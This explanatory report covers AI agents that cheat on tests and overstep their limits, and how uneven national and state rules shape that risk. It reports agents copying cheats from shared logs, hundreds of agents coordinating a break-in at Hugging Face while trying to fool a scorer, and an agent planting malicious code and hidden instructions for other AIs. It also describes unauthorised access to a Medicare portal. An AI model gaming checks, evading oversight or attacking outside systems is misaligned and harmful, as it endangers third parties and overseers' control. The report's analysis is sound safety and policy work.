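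Copying can't explain all of the cheating. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents in its network that were free to choose, so most of the 11% that cheated in the first round had not seen its code. Some were probably reacting to honest neighbours whose code had failed. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. The spread also depended heavily on the problem, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second one.

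An agent's behavior also depends on its model. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so these results do not reliably rank the two companies.

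### From cheating to security

The 94% figure is not an estimate of how many agents would join an attack. Giving a false answer to a faulty test harms nobody outside the experiment, and an agent willing to do that may still refuse to steal data.

The way the behaviour spreads probably does carry over. A worm's chance of infecting a machine depends mostly on the machine's software, and a patch can reduce that chance to zero. In Vaid's experiments, the chance that an agent copied a cheat varied from a few per cent to nearly 100%, depending on the label, the warnings and the model. A company that tests an agent in isolation learns little about how it will behave after reading a log full of other agents' shortcuts.

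If an agent finds a forbidden way into a database and a monitor blocks it, the shared record may still contain the method, where every agent that reads it later can learn it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading, and advises labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

The habit persisted to some extent on new tasks. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty shared file. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose shared file had been empty both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore remove much of the effect, provided the new ones don't inherit the old log.

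### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

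On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a message board and asked for help. More than 50 agents were using the board within hours, and about 1,200 had used it by 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. They quickly found a way to work out the correct flags without breaking into anything. They also read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

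The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, as agents were looking for records there that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login credentials and posted them on the board. The next morning the same agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, a second agent confirmed it, and hundreds of others left their tasks to join in. That afternoon, another agent gained deeper access. About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. By early on 12 July they had reached private databases and code. Many of the runs then ended for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging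 Face* (2026).

METR's counts of agents and messages are fairly solid. The investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so they recorded only a little over 90% of it. The findings about motives are weaker because the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where a version of the report was posted as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, argued that an inquiry on these terms should not be called independent. The investigators stand by their conclusions and note that OpenAI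 invited them back twice to examine more data.

### What the number of agents and the link each contributed

Having more agents makes it more likely that at least one will make a rare discovery, and connecting the agents lets the others use it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that breaking into a system takes three separate discoveries, and that each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of making each discovery.

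| | One agent | 1,200 agents, no link | 1,200 agents, linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody makes a given discovery | 0.1% | 70% | 70% |
| Average number of agents able to use it | 0.001 | 1.2 | 839 |
| Chance that at least one agent has all three | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 830,000 | 34% |

The 70% comes from 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, and the 34% is 70% cubed. Adding agents without a link makes each discovery more likely, but a single agent hardly ever ends up with all three. A link is only useful if there are other agents to share discoveries with. The example exaggerates the benefit of adding agents, because copies of the same model tend to try the same things. It probably also exaggerates the benefit of the link, since an agent that makes one discovery is more likely than average to make the next. At Hugging Face, one agent found both the credentials and the first weakness.

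Linked agents also did some kinds of work that a lone agent has no reason to attempt. Some ran experiments so that others could learn, even though the experiments could ruin their own task or would produce results only after their run had ended. METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

Linked agents could also divide up the work. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Most of these agents therefore had their own reason for joining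 and learned from the board where to look.

Coordination caused problems for the agents. They overwrote one another's work, impersonated one another by accident and acted on confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. The mistaken belief about the scorer also spread through the board, and the attack on Hugging Face might never have begun without that belief. METR never saw the agents find a general way to fool the scorer, and found it hard to say how much coordination had helped or distracted them.

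Restraint could also spread. One agent considered emailing a real researcher to get access to some data and asked the board for consent. Another agent objected on ethical grounds, and the agents did not go ahead. Another agent judged the attack malicious and did not take part. But METR found that such hesitation very rarely changed what agents did.

A large group that cannot communicate may behave much like a small one. When Vaid's agents had an empty shared record, 0 of 155 cheated in teams of 7 and 2 of 159 in teams of 256. The Hugging Face case doesn't allow this comparison, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and METR's transcripts cover only those that used the board. A better test would run the same tasks with the same number of agents, both with and without a channel between them.

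OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, before it restarted the tests, but agents were communicating again by 8 July. A board also outlasts the agents that built it, so new agents can read what the old ones left there.

### One agent and a real software project

Later the same month, agents with internet access but no message board took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during an AISI test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

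The gravest incident involved an open-source project, to which an agent submitted a change containing malicious code. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people files and planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

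So an agent does not need a group to attack outsiders. The case also shows how different connections can combine to increase harm. The agent reached its target through the internet, its tools let it submit code and create accounts, and if the maintainer had approved the change, everyone who used the software could have received it. The agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents working on the same challenge found and used them. An open internet connection can therefore become a loose link between agents even if nobody sets one up.

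The scale was very different from that at Hugging Face. If 1,200 unlinked agents overstepped as often as Mythos 5 did in this test, about 250 would overstep. The models and tasks differ too much to treat that as a forecast. But each of those 250 agents would be pursuing whatever targets it happened to find, while about 700 agents at Hugging Face worked on the same target.

One possible explanation is that the agent thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode without internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test to the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on. Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real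 person, but it attacked in every sample when allowed to continue the task. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that an attack would do harm. Opus 5.5 did not attack, perhaps partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test. An agent's answers about what it should do are therefore weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

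### Tests and ordinary use

These incidents happened in unusual conditions. In both, the models were given hacking tasks as tests, and the developers' filters were off. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype the company did not intend to release, and METR attributes only about 5% of the agents involved to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Readers of METR's report pointed out that impossible tasks are a well-known way to provoke cheating. In some of AISI's runs, a prompt error also led the agent to think the challenge had no permitted solution, but in other runs agents overstepped despite having the instructions they needed.

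Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) seems to support this objection. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that a partner had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. These figures can't be used as an incident rate for agents in ordinary use, because the search covered mainly evaluations, training and other internal logs, and Anthropic closely reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access.

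The objection is a good reason not to infer how often ordinary agents attack outsiders, but a weaker reason to expect that they won't. Vaid's agents copied one another even though they ran on released models with no safeguards removed and were explicitly told not to cheat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. Some customers also use models without the usual filters. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the classifiers built into Fable 5, a related model that is generally available.

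Ordinary deployments also grant broad permissions, often for the same reasons as the tests did. A coding agent needs to download software, and an office assistant needs to read email from strangers. These permissions may be more valuable than those in the tests, because they can cover a company's real customer records and payment systems. Agents can also be given impossible tasks outside benchmarks. For example, an employee may well ask an agent to fix a fault using a system the agent has no right to open. As AISI (2026) points out, people increasingly give models long tasks without supervising them, which leaves fewer chances for somebody to notice a problem, as the maintainer did.

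AISI concludes that good containment should not depend on a model complying with its limits. It now requires a specific justification for giving an agent internet access in a test, and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. A business could likewise let a coding agent download only from an approved list and give it no access to payments. Separating agents that have to share work is harder, because they can also communicate through the files and logs they need for the job.

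## How uneven rules could raise or lower the risk

AISI chose to tighten its containment after its agents attacked outsiders. An AI company may or may not be required to do the same, or to tell anybody when an agent gets out, depending on where it is based, where it sells its models and whether it has released the model concerned. These differences might lead a company to move a test somewhere with weaker rules or to keep quiet about an accident.

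### Four kinds of difference

Rules can differ in whom they cover, how much they demand, when their duties start and whether anybody enforces them. A law that applies only to companies with large revenues leaves out a small laboratory with a dangerous model. A 15-day reporting deadline demands less than a 72-hour one. A duty that starts only when a company releases a model doesn't cover accidents in testing before release. Without inspectors to enforce it, a strict law may change less than a mild law that is enforced.

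*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares reporting duties in the EU and in US states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the newer state laws. The state laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning companies that train the largest models.

| Rules | Whom they cover | What they demand | When duties start | Enforcement |
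|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (most powerful general-purpose models) | Developers that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Disputed: at the main training run or at release | European Commission, since August 2026; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026; includes risks from internal use | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
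| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Report within 72 hours; undergo a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Auditors check large developers each year |
| China's generative AI measures | Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion | Before public launch; purely internal research is exempt | Regulators can suspend a service |
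| China's export proposal (October 2026) | Exporters of 23 listed AI technologies | Seek permission to export | Draft; exporters must already register in advance | Commerce ministry |
| US federal law | No general AI statute | No clear duty to report an escaped agent | None | General laws, such as the one on computer fraud |

The laws are hard to rank by strictness. California's covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which the EU's does not mention explicitly, but the EU's fines are far larger. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. A company weighing the cost of breaking a rule also considers how likely a fine is. For example, a 0.1% chance of a $600 million fine and a 60% chance of a $1 million fine both come to $600,000 on average. Nobody can estimate the actual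 chances yet, because New York's law is not in force and the Commission has not opened a formal investigation of a frontier developer.

It is also sometimes unclear which software the rules cover. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, reports that its clients struggle to tell "AI" from traditional software under the definition in the EU's AI Act. This is a problem for makers of statistical tools, but large language models almost certainly fall within the Act.

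Congress could replace the state laws with a single federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. It came close to restricting them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Fischer and Presta found at the end of November 2026 that US reporting duties still depended largely on the states. That September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had also signed a White House accord pledging four layers of controls and audits, but the accord is not a statute.

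### Moving, withholding and relabelling

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or structuring an activity so that weaker rules apply to it. Companies can also keep a product out of a strict market, as some AI companies have done. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, while Ireland's data-protection regulator was asking questions about it. In 2024, Meta withheld its image-reading Llama models from the EU and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both cases mainly concerned personal data, so they are weaker evidence about how companies respond to safety laws.

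Withholding a product does little to keep it from attackers. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in spring 2023, after the data-protection regulator intervened. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing blocks rose at the same time. Criminals can get round a block just as quickly.

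There is less evidence that companies relocate. The clearest cases involve access to chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that US export controls kept out of China. So a restrictive enough rule can lead companies to train models abroad. But there seems to be no clear case of a leading developer moving its headquarters or its training to escape a safety law, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in California.

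Economists have studied the same question about factories for decades. The pollution-haven hypothesis holds that dirty industries move to countries with weak environmental rules. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, examined US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most, but for the average industry, they attributed only about a tenth of the growth in trade to those rising costs. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the wider evidence in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and found small effects on trade, jobs and the location of plants, mostly in industries that use a lot of energy.

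*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) offers a partial explanation. Many of the dirtiest industries have expensive plants that are hard to move, and environmental costs affect trade more in industries that can move easily. In AI, a large data centre is about as hard to move as a steelworks because it needs land and a grid connection, while a small team that rents computing power can switch to another country's machines in an afternoon. If the comparison holds, regulatory arbitrage is more likely among small developers and criminals than among companies that train frontier models.

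Frontier companies may have a cheaper option, which is to keep a model in-house and classify the work as research.

### A race to weaker rules

Governments may weaken their rules because they fear that companies will leave, even if none do. Suppose two countries each earn $50 million a year from AI companies. A country with laxer rules than its neighbour attracts $20 million of the neighbour's business, but each lax country causes accidents that cost both countries $15 million each. The table shows one country's net income in millions of dollars.

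| | Neighbour is strict | Neighbour is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 50 | 15 |
| Lax rules | 55 | 20 |

Each country earns more with lax rules whatever its neighbour does, so both adopt them and end up with $20 million each instead of $50 million. But this result depends on how much business moves. If a lax country attracted only $10 million in business from a strict neighbour, it would earn 50 + 10 − 15 = $45 million, less than the $50 million it would earn by staying strict. The pollution studies suggest that often little business moves, but governments can still compete to loosen their rules if they overestimate how much will.

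Recent evidence on whether competition weakens AI rules is mixed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly to help European companies compete. American state laws on frontier models, however, have become stricter. California's law, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's, signed that December, gives them 72 hours, and the Illinois law of July 2026 adds yearly audits. But New York and Illinois have few frontier developers to lose, so they risk little by being strict. California has more to lose, which makes it a better test, and it passed its law before the other two.

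### The Medicare portal

An incident report mostly helps people other than the company that files it. The victim can fix the vulnerability, and other organisations can check whether they have the same one. The company bears the embarrassment, so it has a reason to delay reporting.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). It had trouble finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. According to the government, the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

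Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The dates below are Australian, and the day counts are calculated from them.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
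| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have heard | 92 |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and 29 more to report it, and the government took nine days to pass the news upwards. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by 26 days, and a 15-day deadline by 14. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because both deadlines count from when the company discovers the incident. Better monitoring could have saved more time than either deadline.

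It is also doubtful that any such deadline applied. The three state laws use essentially the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met it. Reports under California's law go to the state's emergency office, so even a report filed on time might not have reached the Australian government. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, and its government now plans to introduce one in 2027.

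The case is therefore weak evidence that *differences* between laws cause harm. If every country had copied California's law word for word, the gap would have remained. A duty to tell victims directly, whatever country they were in, would have closed it.

OpenAI's first email was late and incomplete. In it, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's later public account lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Since a month of investigation did not prevent the error, a quick notice followed by corrections would probably have served Australia better.

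It is still unclear how serious the breach was. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, studied archived copies of the portal and found that the portal sent its own queries to an address that required no login. Some of what the agent did may therefore have been ordinary use of the site, although this would not explain everything in OpenAI's later account. Nobody has published the agent's activity logs. The prime minister's main complaint was that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*), and that holds however serious the breach was.

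Google, like OpenAI, was slow to disclose an incident. According to Fischer and Presta, it waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

### Tests that escape

On paper, the EU's law is the most powerful of those in the table. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the dispute over whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has asked OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the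 Office found them insufficient.

Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In early December, the Commission said officially that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The dispute centres on two exemptions. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception, which Zhang Ying (2026), in a commentary for Internet Law Review, considers a structural gap. OpenAI's main model in the Hugging Face case was a prototype that the company did not intend to release, so its lawyers could argue that the Act never applied to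 the model.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes the same view. This is a good answer for a model that the developer later sells, but it is less convincing for a prototype that the developer never releases, because a lifecycle duty applies only to models that the Act covers.

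Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, proposes a reading between the two. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the developer's own use in the EU. Pistillo argues that the Act applies if a company's staff there use an unreleased system in their everyday work. It would not apply to a system that exists only for scientific research, or to testing before any internal use begins, so an ordinary laboratory test would probably be exempt. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

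The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents attacked real systems, so one could argue that the exemption stopped applying when they escaped. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which fits a planned trial much better than an escape. Perhaps the Commission could most easily apply the Act to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that ran a small share of the agents. If OpenAI was already offering it in the EU in July, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it.

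Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar whom Soares interviewed, says the difficulty arises because the AI Act regulates products. Its main concepts concern putting things on a market, and a test that goes wrong doesn't fit them well.

The duty to report is just as unclear. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but filed no formal report about an earlier one at RubyGems, a library of software packages, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. RubyGems had suspended new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times's *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). The public learned of OpenAI's part from independent researchers in September. OpenAI says that its agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

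The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face attack arguably falls outside this definition. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding.

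If the exemption does cover tests that escape containment, companies could use the easy form of arbitrage described earlier. They would have duties for the released model, which runs with its safety filters on, but none for the prototype they test with the filters off. California might then be the stricter place to test a model, because its law requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

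US states have also gone to court. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Florida had sued the company in June and eight state attorneys general in October, but those cases concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children. Lawsuits can cover conduct that a reporting law misses, but they come after the harm, and a ruling on what counts as adequate containment could take years.

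### Offenders in another country

Prosecutors can find an AI developer but may still struggle to charge it, because the main US law on hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that when an agent acts on its own, it is not clear who that person is.

Criminal groups' intentions are usually clear, but the groups are hard to reach. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia's constitution bars the extradition of its citizens, so the charges mainly limit where the six can travel. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, commits its members to share evidence and cooperate on extradition, but neither Russia nor China has joined.

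A simple model shows how much one safe haven can matter. If new groups form at a steady rate and police break up a fixed share of existing groups each year, the number settles at

active groups = new groups per year / share broken up per year

With five new groups a year and a 5% annual chance of arrest, there are 5 / 0.05 = 100 active groups, as in the earlier example. If every country raised that chance to 20%, there would be 25. If one country stayed at 5% and one in five new groups started there, the total would be 1 / 0.05 + 4 / 0.20 = 40. Half of those groups would be in that country because groups there last four times as long. If all new groups started there, the total would return to 100.

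Uneven enforcement of ordinary criminal law gives fraud groups safe havens, and did so long before AI. AI may make this problem worse, because a group in a haven can now write convincing messages in languages that none of its members speak. Differences between AI laws have little to do with the problem, because fraudsters in any country would ignore requirements such as publishing a safety framework.

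### Averages, weakest links and best shots

How much one country's weak rules matter depends on how all countries' efforts combine. *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes a low, round island divided into wedges, where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. This is a weakest-link problem because water comes over the lowest stretch of wall in a storm, so that stretch determines how well everyone is protected.

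In a best-shot problem, the outcome depends only on the greatest single effort. Hirshleifer's example was a ring of missile batteries around a city, where one hit on the incoming missile saves everyone. In a total-effort problem, the outcome depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

Suppose five countries' rules score 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2 out of 10 for strictness. The table shows what happens when one country raises its score by two points.

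| Scores | Average (total effort) | Lowest (weakest link) | Highest (best shot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 6.8 | 2 | 8 |
| 10, 8, 8, 8, 2 | 7.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 4 | 7.2 | 4 | 8 |

The average rises equally in both cases, but only the last row improves a weakest-link problem. Most real cases fall somewhere between the average and the minimum. If a share *m* of the people whom the rules are meant to restrain can move to the weakest country, and the rest are spread evenly, the average strictness they face is

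(1 − *m*) × 6.8 + *m* × 2

The result is 6.3 if 10% are able to move and 4.4 if half are, so the evidence on relocation matters a great deal to the whole argument.

The release of open-weight models is close to a pure weakest-link problem, because a model published in one country is available in all the others. But a country with weak rules raises the risk elsewhere only if someone there can train a capable model.

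Chinese companies release the best open models, so China's rules on release matter more than most. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describe the controls on AI exports that China's commerce ministry proposed on 16 October 2026. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licences for open-source exports. One of the ministry's stated aims is to prevent misuse, but the draft would do little about a criminal abroad who downloads an open Chinese model.

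Accidents at frontier developers differ because few companies can have them and most of those companies are American, so the five scores need to be weighted by each country's share of frontier development. If 80% of that development takes place in the country that scores 2, and the rest is spread evenly among the others, the weighted average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2. If the 80% is in one of the countries that score 8, the average is 7.7. One country's law can therefore be nearly decisive, whatever the others do. For the incidents of summer 2026, that country was the United States, where the rules come mostly from the states.

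Some defences are best-shot problems. When one regulator makes a developer repair a dangerous flaw in a model, users everywhere get the repaired version. Similarly, governments without a testing institute can use AISI's published tests. Incident reporting is closer to total effort, since each report adds to shared knowledge, provided that regulators share the reports they receive.

Hirshleifer stressed that people are less tempted to leave the work to others in a weakest-link problem than in a best-shot problem, because a resident who neglects the sea wall floods their own land too. This applies only partly to open-weight release. A country that allows risky releases also suffers from the attacks they make possible, but its companies may gain enough from the releases to outweigh its share of the harm.

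### The case for leaving rules uneven

Differences between rules can be useful while nobody knows which rules work. In a 1932 US Supreme Court dissent, Justice Louis Brandeis made the classic argument that a single state can serve as a laboratory and try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. The state laws offer a modest version of this. From 2028, researchers could compare developers' incidents before and after Illinois introduces audits. The comparison would be imperfect, because the same few companies operate in every state and many other things will change by then.

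A strict market can also raise standards elsewhere. Anu Bradford (2020) calls this *The Brussels Effect*. If a company finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world than several versions, it follows the rules of its strictest important market everywhere. Companies seldom train a separate frontier model for each region because training is expensive, so any safety work the EU requires before release can benefit users in Australia too. Companies can more easily vary deployment by region, as the delays to Bard and Llama showed.

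The strictest deadline for reporting incidents is also likely to become the normal one for large developers covered by the laws of California, New York and Illinois. From January 2027, these developers will have 72 hours to report some incidents to New York and Illinois, and 15 days to report them to California. Once a developer has prepared a report for New York, it gains almost nothing by waiting another 12 days to send it to California.

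Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has explained how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This is weak evidence for the Brussels effect, because a company can describe its existing practices in the code's terms without changing them.

A uniform rule may also be wrong everywhere at once. Suppose lawmakers have a 60% chance of choosing a rule that works. If five countries adopt one rule together, there is a 40% chance that all five have a bad one. If each chooses independently, the chance that all five choose badly is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, and the countries that chose badly can later copy one that chose well. In practice, lawmakers copy one another from the start, so the advantage of choosing separately is smaller than this example suggests.

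For a weakest-link problem, a common rule is better on the same figures. It has a 60% chance of being good, while the chance that five independent choices are all good is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The case for variety is therefore good for audits and reporting formats, where every country can learn from one success, but poor for the release of dangerous open-weight models, where a single failure affects every country and nobody can undo it.

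A federal law in the United States could let state experiments continue. In September, OpenAI called for binding national rules, which Euronews described as a U-turn (*OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules*, 2026). Such rules could set a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. Suppose three states score 8, 5 and 2 for the strictness of their rules, an average of 5. A floor of 4 raises only the weakest state's score, and the average becomes 5.7. A single national standard of 4 that overrides all state laws also raises the weakest to 4, but it lowers the average to 4. It also halves the strictness in the state that scored 8, which matters most if most frontier developers work there.

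## How risk frameworks and laws represent the three factors

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both use training compute to define which models they cover. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models normally start at 10²⁵. Only the AI Act has a comparable figure for connectivity, and neither law has one for uneven regulation.

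A risk framework can measure each of the three factors, make it a trigger for duties, describe it as background or leave it out. The table shows how six frameworks treat them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. Developers' own frameworks are company policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting duties under the EU's AI Act.

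| Framework | Computing power | Connectivity | Uneven regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Background, and an indicator for governments to track | Background | Background |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Measured | Background | Background |
| NIST's framework | Background, as an environmental cost | Background, as a kind of harm | Not at all |
| Developers' frameworks | Trigger for new tests in two early versions | Mostly not at all | Rivals' weaker safeguards can loosen OpenAI's |
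| EU AI Act | Trigger | Measured in part, by number of users | Not at all |
| EU Code of Practice | Background, as a source of risk | Background, as a source of risk | Not at all |

None of the six includes an estimate of how much any of the three conditions adds to expected losses.

### Sorting risks with a formula

The Federation of American Scientists defines risk as threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, and splits threat into intent and capability. It uses the formula as a heuristic rather than a literal equation, to sort policies by which term they reduce. The Federation developed the analysis with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funded the work, and drew on workshops with over 300 people.

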